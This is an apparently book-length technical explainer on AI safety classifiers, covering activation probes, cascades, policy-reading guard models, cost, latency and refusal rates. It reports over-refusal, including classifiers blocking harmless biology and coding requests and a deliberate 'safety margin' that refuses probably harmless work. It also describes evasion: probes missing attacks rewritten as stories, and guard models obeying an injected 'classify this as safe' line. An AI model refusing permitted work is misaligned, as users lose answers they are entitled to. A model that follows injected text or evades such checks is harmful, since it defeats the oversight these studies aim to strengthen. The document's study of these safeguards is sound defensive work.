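An activation probe doesn't need to read the text at all, because the generator has already done so. After each token, the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ takes the activations from all the generator's layers and joins them into one long list of numbers, *ψ*<sub>t</sub>. It then computes the probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*W* · *ψ*<sub>t</sub> + *b*)

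The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in *W*, adds up the results and adds a constant, *b*, to get the logit. The function σ turns the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, large positive logits give probabilities near 1, and large negative ones give probabilities near 0. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, not the generator. The probe adds a tiny fraction of the compute that even a small language model uses.

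Cunningham and colleagues average the logits of the latest 16 tokens during training, because a score based on one token can jump for no good reason. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 10, the average is about −2.2, so the one high logit doesn't trigger an alarm. Shorter and longer windows worked less well. On live traffic, the system uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

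Labelling whole exchanges causes the same problem for the probe as for the output classifier. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, but one continues with instructions for a weapon and is labelled "harmful", while the other is labelled "harmless". If every token counts equally in training, the two labels pull the probe's score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

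Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each token a weight that depends on its averaged logit, *z*<sub>t</sub>:

*w*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>/τ)

The training loss measures the probe's error, counting each token's error in proportion to this weight. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1. Suppose the averaged logits at five points in a harmful exchange are −4, −4, −3, 1 and 4. The last point gets about 95% of the weight, and the first three together get less than 0.2%. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears.

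In a harmless exchange, training also puts the weight on the highest score, which is the worst mistake there. It therefore penalizes a confident false alarm severely, which makes sense when one flag can cut off the rest of an answer. Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one about a third that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. That is plausible, but this test can't establish it because the attackers had not been trying to fool a probe.

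Other researchers have also found that checks with very little overhead can match a separate guard. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested ToRA, a streaming check for locally run models that adds almost as little compute as a probe. The study measured F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. ToRA beat a separate guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, on 12 of 17 benchmarks, by an average of 1.0 point on answers and 1.7 points on prompts.

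Training a simple probe is quick. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, includes a small example program that collects one activation for each labelled text, trains the probe, tests it on new texts, and saves it with a record of the layer and token position it reads. The live system uses that record to read activations from the same place. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop, using 2,000 online comments and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. With larger models, storing activations becomes a burden, and Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute them during training than to move them in and out of storage.

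The main restriction on probes is that they need access to the model's activations, which a company doesn't have if it rents the model through an interface that returns only text. A company that runs its own model has to train a new probe whenever it replaces the model. A separate text classifier doesn't need activations and can stay in use when the model is replaced.

### Finding one harmful request in a long prompt

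Probes can go wrong when live traffic differs from their training data, as Google's work on its Gemini models shows. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only what users send, not the model's answers. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, many with over 900,000 tokens of code around a single request.

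A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because one harmful request hardly changes an average over so much harmless code. Probes that used the highest single score instead caught nearly all of these attacks, but some raised far too many false alarms, with one flagging 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The researchers chose a probe that computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result, a compromise much like Anthropic's smoothing. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

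Kramár and colleagues found that the way a probe combines its scores affected its error far more than the random starting point of its training. They trained each design 100 times, and choosing the best design instead of the simplest reduced the error over 13 times as much as choosing the best of the 100 runs typically did. The chosen probe still missed 42% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but a probe alone isn't a reliable defense against people who hide their intent.

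### Chaining the stages

A cascade gives the difficult cases to a stronger model. In Anthropic's first version, a small text classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. In the production version, a probe has taken over the first stage:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the answer.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other classifier reads it.
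3. If the score passes the threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic in a December 2025 trial, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku 4.5 classifier.
4. The system combines the two logits and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

With the weights given earlier, the last step is:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 · *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 · *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

If the probe's logit is 3, the result is 1.2 when the classifier's logit is −1 and −0.6 when it is −5. With a blocking threshold of 0, the classifier's logit would have to be strongly negative to outweigh the probe's.

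Anthropic keeps the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on stored attacks, the two together did clearly better than either alone, and better than two text classifiers together. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, so the reported improvement may be slightly too large. But equal weights did almost as well, so the result doesn't depend on precise tuning.

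The cascade can catch only what its first stage flags, since the second stage checks only those exchanges. When Anthropic built its earlier cascade, it set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of its known attacks. It accepted many false alarms as a result, but these led only to a second check.

Kramár and colleagues at Google use two thresholds, so that prompts with low probe scores pass, those with high scores are flagged, and only those in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the language model handled about 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Anthropic's cascade rechecks every suspicious exchange, while Google's flags the prompts with the highest probe scores without rechecking them. This saves some calls to the larger model, but any false alarms among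 those prompts go uncorrected.

In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI instead uses a first classifier that only picks out content about the subject, and a stronger model then decides whether that content breaks the rules. Recognising biology is easier than recognising a dangerous biology question, so a very small model can handle the first step. The drawback is that harmless questions, such as a student's homework question about cells, also go to the stronger model.

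### Giving the classifier the rules at run time

OpenAI's stronger model, Safety Reasoner, reads a written policy each time it makes a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it and announces two open models that work the same way, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The operator supplies a policy and the content to judge, and the model writes its reasoning and a verdict. A gaming forum, for instance, could write its own policy on posts about cheating.

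An Anthropic classifier learns mostly from examples. The constitution shapes the training data, but the finished classifier is given at most a short description of its task, so changing the rules normally requires new data and more training. This can be a particular problem for a company that uses someone else's classifier. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that such a classifier's definition of harm is fixed during training and may not match the company's own policy. The paper proposes adding a lightweight layer that estimates whether each verdict is correct under the company's policy, corrects it if necessary, and warns when the traffic starts to change.

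With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can edit the policy instead. It often launches a new product with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. The model also checks images and videos step by step while OpenAI's systems generate them.

This flexibility comes with some loss of accuracy. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The open models also need a lot of time and compute, so the company recommends them when the rules change quickly, examples are scarce or a good explanation matters more than speed. To reduce the compute and delay from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content the model checks, and sometimes lets the model finish after the user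 has received the answer.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to match the correct labels under all of them. Safety Reasoner did this for 52.2% of the items, the larger open model for 46.3% and the smaller one for 43.6%. The general-purpose model behind the larger one scored 32.5%, so the additional training helped. Because a single mistake made the whole item count as wrong, the models' accuracy on individual policies is much higher than these percentages.

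The model's written reasoning is useful for finding ambiguous rules, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

A classifier that follows written rules may also follow instructions hidden in the text it reviews. OpenAI tested whether a user could make the models break an instruction from the operator. The larger safeguard model followed the operator's instruction 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the models they came from. These were chat tests, and OpenAI doesn't recommend the safeguard models for chat, so the results only hint at what might happen in a filter. A builder can easily test a filter for this weakness by adding a line such as "classify this as safe" to harmful examples.

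The two approaches also work well together. A company could start with a model that reads the policy, have people review its verdicts, and train a faster classifier on the reviewed verdicts once the policy is stable. Anthropic did something similar with its probe, which learned from a large classifier's scores instead of the original labels.

### Training a guard on critiques

A separate classifier can also produce a critique, like the one in a critique-and-revise loop. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used two larger models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, to explain the labels in a public set of prompts and answers that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. It then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to produce both the label and the explanation.

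ThinkGuard gives its verdict before its critique, so an operator can save compute by stopping generation after the verdict. This order also means that the critique can't affect the verdict on that exchange. Any benefit to the verdict must come from training, where learning to explain the labels may have taught the model more about what makes an answer unsafe. Safety Reasoner, by contrast, reasons before it gives a verdict.

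To measure the benefit of the critiques, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on the labels alone. Across four benchmarks, the average F1 score was 64.4 for the original model, 72.3 after training on labels and 74.8 after training on labels and critiques. Most of the improvement came from the labels. The critiques made little difference on two of the benchmarks, including the one from the same source as the training data. They raised the score from 56.0 to 63.5 on a set of real chatbot conversations, and from 73.8 to 78.7 on a set with many deliberately deceptive prompts. Adding critiques does not slow the finished classifier, so a builder who already has labelled examples could try it, and should test the result on data from a different source.

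## Working out the cost and the delay

A builder should work out a check's compute and delay separately. A review that runs after the user has the answer can use a lot of compute without making anyone wait, while a quick check that uses very little compute can cause a long wait if the system holds back the answer until all of it has been written and checked. The examples below use a generator that writes a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which takes 10 seconds.

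### Self-review

Most of the extra compute in self-review goes into the tokens that the generator writes on top of the answer itself:

extra compute = (*v* + *f* · (*c* + *r*)) / *a*

Here *a*, *v*, *c* and *r* are the lengths of the answer, the verdict, the critique and the rewrite, and *f* is the share of answers that the system critiques and rewrites.

A full loop that critiques and rewrites every answer needs no separate verdict, so *v* is 0 and *f* is 1. A 200-token critique and a 500-token rewrite add 700 tokens, or 140%. The whole process takes 24 seconds. If the system streams the rewrite without checking it, the user sees nothing for the first 14 seconds, while the generator writes the draft and the critique. If the generator critiques the rewrite too, the wait grows to 28 seconds.

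A 30-token verdict adds only 6%, or 0.6 seconds. If the system then critiques and rewrites the 1% of answers that the verdict flags, the average increase is 7.4%, because the full loop adds 140% to each flagged answer. If the verdict flagged 5% of answers, the average increase would be 13%, less than a tenth of what running the full loop on every answer adds.

These percentages depend heavily on the answer's length. The same verdict adds 60% to a 50-token answer and 0.6% to a 5,000-token one. Microsoft advises customers of its hosted models to set the limit on output tokens as low as possible and to use stop sequences, which end generation at a chosen piece of text. Both are easy to apply when the verdict has a fixed format.

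### What the KV cache saves

The formula leaves out the text the model reads before writing the verdict. A model reads many tokens at once, so reading is faster than writing, but each token needs about the same compute. The KV cache lets the model avoid reprocessing text it has already processed. Suppose a conversation, including the answer, is 10,000 tokens long and the review instruction adds 100. With the cache, the model processes 130 tokens to produce a 30-token verdict. Without it, the model processes 10,130, about 78 times as many.

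The stored result for each token depends on everything before it, so the cache can be reused only up to the first token that differs. An operator loses most or all of it by putting the review question before the conversation, by starting a fresh context with new instructions, or by wrapping the prompt and draft in JSON, as Kim and colleagues did. Servers also delete old caches to free memory, so if the review runs much later, the model may have to process everything again.

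An operator who pays by the token should include prices in these calculations, because providers usually charge more for output than for input, and many discount cached input.

A separate classifier can't use the generator's cache, because its weights are different, but it can keep its own. Cunningham and colleagues report that caching lets their exchange classifier follow an answer as it streams without much overhead. Suppose a classifier checks a 500-token answer every 50 tokens, after a 2,000-token prompt. With a cache, it processes 2,500 tokens in total, compared with 22,750 if it started again for each check.

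### Separate classifiers and cascades

A classifier that reads the same text as the generator and writes only a short label adds compute roughly in proportion to its size. One a tenth the size of the generator adds about 10%, and one the same size adds about 100%. This is why Kramár and colleagues warn that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost.

A cascade runs its first stage on everything and its second only on the share *e* that the first escalates:

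cost = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* · *c*<sub>2</sub>

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of running each stage on all traffic. Anthropic's earlier cascade of two text classifiers provides a check on the formula. Its first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

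A cascade always uses at least as much compute as its first stage. Even if the first stage of this one had escalated nothing, it would have saved only two-thirds of the compute, so to save more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used much less. An activation probe uses almost none. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute for a 27-billion-parameter generator with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. For each token, the probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so even a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many as the probe. The generator itself needs 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent.

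The table gives the compute of Anthropic's four systems, with the last generation set to 100.

| Classifier system | Relative compute |
|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 |
| Production cascade, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 |

These numbers compare the classifier systems with each other, so the production cascade's 3.5% is relative to the compute of the 2025 classifiers, not the generator. Relative to the generator, Anthropic puts the extra compute at 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers and roughly 1% for the new system "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". This is consistent with the 3.5% figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage depends on the generator, so the same classifier would add about 5% to one that needed a fifth as much compute as Opus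 4.0.

The cascade formula also roughly fits the last two rows of the table. Dividing 27.8 by 0.433 gives about 64 as the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The production cascade escalated 5.5% of traffic, and dividing 3.5 by 0.055 also gives about 64. However, Cunningham and colleagues also report that the updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold from 150, which would make it 50. A builder can use the formula for a first estimate but can expect errors of this size.

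The escalated share should be measured on live traffic, because test data can be misleading. On stored exchanges about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Cunningham and colleagues found that putting a probe in front of a small classifier could cut compute 100-fold without letting more attacks through. The 5.5% escalated share comes from a month in which the system scored live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in the background, and at that rate compute falls only about 18-fold.

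The cost on Google's test sets, which contain only prompts, also varies with the share escalated. Kramár and colleagues report that inference for their cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as for Flash alone. By the formula, that corresponds to sending about 2% of prompts to Flash. Sending 8%, as in the version described earlier, would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything, if those prompts were of average length.

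OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else, somewhat less than the 23.7% for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. The usual share is probably lower than 16%, because that figure is a maximum and OpenAI often uses relatively large amounts of compute for safety reasoning when it launches a model.

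### How long the user waits

The delay depends mostly on how much of the answer the system holds back. If it holds back everything, the user waits for the generator to finish and then for the check. In the running example, with a classifier that takes 36 milliseconds, the user sees nothing for 10.04 seconds. Nearly all of that wait is for the generator, so a faster classifier would hardly help. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most deployed guardrails still inspect a complete prompt or response.

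A streaming check shortens the wait by releasing the answer in pieces. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, present a classifier with about 4 billion parameters that checks an answer roughly a sentence at a time. A buffer holds each piece until the classifier has passed it, and meanwhile the generator writes the next one. Suppose an answer has *n* pieces, and each takes *t* seconds to write and *g* seconds to check. If the generator pauses for every check, the answer finishes late by

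delay = *n* · *g*

If the generator keeps writing during the checks, the delay is

delay = *g* + (*n* − 1) · max(0, *g* − *t*)

The second term is zero as long as the classifier can check a piece faster than the generator can write one.

The answers in the researchers' test averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing for every check added 576 milliseconds. Checking while the generator kept writing added 36 milliseconds when the generator wrote up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the classifier fell behind and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds, close to the 107 that the formula gives. These figures come from a simulation that replayed stored answers. On a live service, queues and network delays would add to them.

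The next table applies these sums to the 500-token answer, with 10-token pieces for the streaming check and 36 milliseconds for each classifier call.

| Design | Extra tokens from the generator | First words appear after | Answer is complete after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | Almost no wait | 10 s |
| 30-token verdict after release | 6% | Almost no wait | 10 s |
| 30-token verdict before release | 6% | 10.6 s | 10.6 s |
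| Full loop, rewrite unchecked | 140% | 14 s | 24 s |
| Full loop, rewrite critiqued again | 180% | 28 s | 28 s |
| Separate classifier on the whole answer | None | 10.04 s | 10.04 s |
| Separate streaming classifier | None | 0.24 s | 10.04 s |

Streaming also saves compute when it stops a harmful answer early. Across five test sets, Yu and colleagues saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer. But harmful answers are rare in live traffic. If one answer in a thousand were unsafe, even the largest saving would average less than half a token per answer over all traffic.

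A streaming classifier needs training on partial answers. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model designed for complete text, had an F1 score of 95.3 on the complete answers in one of five test sets. When it read the safe answers in that set piece by piece, it wrongly flagged 45% of them at some point. SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues trained on partial answers, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe answers across the five sets, which is still far too many for a check that blocks answers on a public service.

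The classifier may not need much of the answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trained a streaming monitor on labels for individual tokens as well as whole answers. The monitor read an average of 18% of the answer and was about as accurate as a check on the full text. In the running example, 18% is 90 tokens, or 1.8 seconds.

A check that runs after the text is released adds no delay, but the user can read everything that appears before the verdict. If a filter returned a verdict every 1,000 characters, or about 250 English tokens, up to five seconds of harmful text could appear before the first flag.

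### Measured latencies

Published latencies for guard models come from benchmarks, and results for the same model can differ by a factor of seven. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.6 milliseconds per input for Qwen3Guard-8B, while *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports 423 to 486 milliseconds, depending on the length of the text.

The main reason is probably batching, in which a server processes several inputs together. Liu and colleagues measured time per input in batches of eight. If they divided each batch's time by eight, a whole batch took about half a second, close to the other result. Zaratiana and colleagues also report that the model handled 14 inputs a second in batches of eight, or about 71 milliseconds each. All the results in a batch usually arrive together, so a user would wait about half a second. The time per input is more useful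 for working out how many machines a service needs.

Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the time depended largely on how much each guard wrote:

| Guard model | Tokens written for a verdict | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 3 | 29 ms |
| ThinkGuard-8B, verdict only | 7 | 38 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 12 | 64 ms |
| REALGUARD-8B | 15 | 57 ms |
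| GuardReasoner-8B | 285 | 792 ms |

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, while REALGUARD reasons in the model's internal states rather than in words. REALGUARD was about 14 times as fast, and its average F1 score was slightly higher (84.9 compared with 84.0). ThinkGuard writes its critique after the verdict, which takes another 1,453 milliseconds, so stopping at the verdict saves almost all of the model's running time.

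GLiGuard is much smaller, with 0.3 billion parameters, and produces all its labels in one pass without generating text. It took 26 milliseconds to process 64 tokens and 73 milliseconds to process 1,024. Its average F1 score on answers was 82.7, compared with 84.1 for Qwen3Guard-8B. GLiGuard's developers ran these tests themselves on a single A100, an older data-centre chip.

The time a check takes affects how long each piece of a streamed answer should be. If a check takes 426 milliseconds and the generator writes a 10-token piece every 200 milliseconds, the classifier falls further behind with each piece, and a 500-token answer finishes 11.5 seconds late. With 25-token pieces, the generator takes 500 milliseconds per piece, so the classifier keeps up and the delay falls to 0.43 seconds. An operator should time the check under realistic load before choosing the length of the pieces.

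Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* avoids the batching problem by sending one request at a time. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models are included in the test. It gave each model 450 prompts, and ran most of the models on recent NVIDIA chips, timing them on the same machine. This is a fair measure of the delay one user would experience on an idle server, but it leaves out network delays and competing requests. The test used OpenAI's moderation model through OpenAI's hosted service, so its time isn't directly comparable with the others.

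The benchmark covers only prompt checks, whose delay is easier to hide from the user. Artificial Analysis points out that a system can often run a prompt check alongside the main request, but may have to hold text back for an output check. If the prompt check and the generator start together, the user waits longer only if the check finishes after the generator produces its first token.

A full pipeline can be slower than its individual models. According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's developer site, the first layer of guards adds about half a second of delay, and later layers add little more. As NVIDIA added layers, throughput fell about 13%, from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens a second.

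Timings for self-review are much scarcer. Fonseca and colleagues measured one version on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the model judged its finished answer and replaced it with a refusal if it was unsafe. On jailbreak prompts, this took 4.608 seconds per token, compared with 0.226 without a check. This 20-fold difference overstates the delay because the researchers divided the total time by the number of tokens in the final output, which was often a short refusal. For example, a 250-token draft takes 56.5 seconds at 0.226 seconds per token. If the user receives only a 12-token refusal, the drafting time alone works out to 4.7 seconds per token, although the verdict and refusal add little to the actual wait.

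The same study compared two ways of checking an answer as the model writes it. On ordinary tasks, generation took 0.306 seconds per token with a small classifier that read the generator's activations, and 0.929 with WildGuard, a separate guard model with 7 billion parameters. WildGuard can't reuse the generator's activations, so it has to process the text again. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard added very little time, at 0.243 seconds per token, probably because the system steers each answer only once and can stop checking after it finds a problem, usually near the beginning. An operator who timed such a check only on attacks would badly underestimate the delay for ordinary users.

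## Deciding what happens to a flagged answer

When a check flags an answer, the system can block it, rewrite it, hand the request to a weaker model, or queue the conversation for a person to review. The choice depends on the kind of harm, whether the user has already read the answer, and how many flags are wrong. When harm is rare, most flags are usually wrong, so the operator has to consider how each option affects harmless users.

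### Four ways to respond

Any check can block an answer, because blocking needs only a score and a threshold. A separate classifier usually blocks, since it can't write a better answer. A block can simply end the stream. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* describes a 2025 design in which the stop signal came with no message for the user, and developers had to remove or change the refused turn or the refusals would continue. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a newer signal that usually names a category, such as cyber or biology, so the developer's software can treat each category differently.

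Rewriting a flagged answer requires a model that generates text, which a critique-and-revise loop already has. If one tip in an otherwise good answer about cleaning a bathroom would produce a toxic gas, the loop can remove the tip and keep the rest, while a classifier by itself can only stop the answer. But the model may still follow a jailbreak in the prompt when it rewrites, as Kim and colleagues found, and a rewrite comes too late for text the user has already read. Rewriting therefore suits mild harms and users who aren't attacking the system, like those of the exercise-coaching app.

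Handing a flagged request to a weaker model works when the harm depends on the stronger model's ability. Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk ones. This would do little against hateful messages, which a weaker model can write just as well.

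Human review suits checks that finish after the user has the answer, including self-assessment. Review requires the company to keep the conversations, which some customers won't accept. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread over many requests and to identify false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

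### How many flags are right

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 1,000 of them are harmful, and the check catches 900 of those. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so about 15% of its flags are correct. At a rate of 1%, it flags about 100,000 harmless exchanges, and under 1% of its flags are correct.

The result depends just as much on how common harm is, which operators rarely know precisely:

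| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Correct flags at a 0.05% false-positive rate | Correct flags at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 0.09% |

In the middle row, an automatic block would stop between five and six harmless answers for every harmful one at the lower rate, and 111 at the higher rate. Many people would accept even 111 wrong refusals to stop one set of instructions for a biological weapon, but few would accept that many to stop one rude joke. Handing over to a weaker model instead of blocking makes each mistake less serious, so the operator can tolerate more of them.

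Users would notice the difference. If wrong refusals fell at random, someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would have a 1% chance of getting at least one that day at the lower rate and an 18% chance at the higher rate. In practice they cluster on certain users, so a toxicologist might get several a day and a novelist none.

The check with the 1% false-positive rate can still help choose what people review. It narrows 10 million exchanges to about 101,000 and keeps 90% of the harmful ones, so a reviewer would find one harmful exchange in every 112 instead of one in 10,000. At two minutes each, reading all the flagged exchanges would take about 3,400 hours, so the operator needs to rank them by severity or by account. A harmless user with 20 messages has about a one-in-1,000 chance of three or more false flags in a day. A user who makes ten harmful requests would almost certainly get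 at least three flags. Anthropic uses self-assessment in this way. With a million active users, about 1,000 harmless accounts would still reach three flags every day, so a person should review an account before the company closes it.

### Refusal rates on live traffic

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added refusals on 0.38% of live traffic, or 38,000 in every 10 million exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, reports 0.05% for its production system, or 5,000 in every 10 million. The 0.05% figure comes from a trial that ran in the background and refused no one, so it doesn't include the effect of users rephrasing a refused question and trying again.

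The nearly eightfold difference between the two numbers isn't a clean measure of improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the new system refuses about a third less than that. The rebuilt system evidently differs from the original, and part of the gap between them may come from their thresholds, which the researchers chose in different ways.

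Two other systems in the study refused less live traffic than the production system, though both used far more compute. The single exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the cascade of two text classifiers refused 0.036%. The researchers had set the exchange classifier and the rebuilt older design to refuse the same 0.1% of public conversations, but the exchange classifier refused about half as much live traffic as the older design. An operator who sets a threshold on public data should expect a different refusal rate on live traffic and measure it.

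These rates also leave out refusals by the generator. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes a classifier's stop signal from a refusal that the model writes as ordinary text. An operator has to count both to find out how often users fail to get an answer.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected partners because it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice.

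Anthropic reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions. The 0.05% above is a share of individual queries, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If a session had 20 exchanges and flags occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, or about five times the earlier rate. Some increase was likely, because the new classifiers also cover cybersecurity and distillation.

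An average over all sessions is also a poor guide to what users in the affected fields experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects counts from outside testers. Artificial Analysis saw handovers on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. The testers behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, reported refusals on about 35% of the tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

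Vals AI's results also show how much a handover can raise a model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, but it was nearly always good enough for these harmless questions.

According to Anthropic, if a classifier stops a streamed answer partway, the weaker model continues from the text written so far. If the answer isn't streamed, the system discards the partial text and the weaker model starts again. Either way, the weaker model has to read the conversation from the beginning. For about an hour, the system can send later turns straight to the weaker model, which avoids a predictable refusal on each one. The weaker model, Opus 4.8, has its own safeguards, and a builder who copies this design should also check the weaker model's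 answers, especially when it continues from text that a classifier has just flagged.

Anthropic's apps switch models by default when a classifier flags a conversation. If a user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead and the user can edit their message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers also read files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a switch.

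Many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It calls this band of requests the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also limits small jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless material.

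For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as breaking into a system to test its defences. The classifiers should block this too, although security professionals do it every day.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
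- **Benign use**, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw. Any block here is probably a false positive.

A reported false-positive rate depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. If the classifier refuses a professional tester's request, the tester will consider that an error, but under Anthropic's rules the classifier has worked correctly. Before comparing two vendors' rates, a buyer should ask which requests each vendor counts as harmless.

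Some ordinary requests fell within the margin, including "What is protein?" in the first days. In July, after a reported jailbreak and a temporary withdrawal under US export controls, Anthropic re-released the model with an additional classifier that flagged harmless coding more often. it-daily's *False Positives* describes the model refusing to scan code for unused lines, and projects being blocked because they contained words such as "security", "unsafe" or "hook". "Unsafe" is a standard keyword in Rust, one of the programming languages most affected.

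Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It later described the harmless uses in more detail in the classifier's constitution, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut handovers of biology questions to a weaker model by about 85% in testing, while the classifier still generally triggered on dangerous research. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5.

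Anthropic's pricing gives a rough indication of where its classifiers still wrongly refuse requests. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier refuses before the model has written anything, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. These categories include biology but not cybersecurity.

Anthropic presented the wide margin as the alternative to holding the model back for weeks or months. Later in the year, it was more cautious with new models. Its chief executive wrote on November 30 that the company had paused their general release so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

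### Safeguards that users can't see

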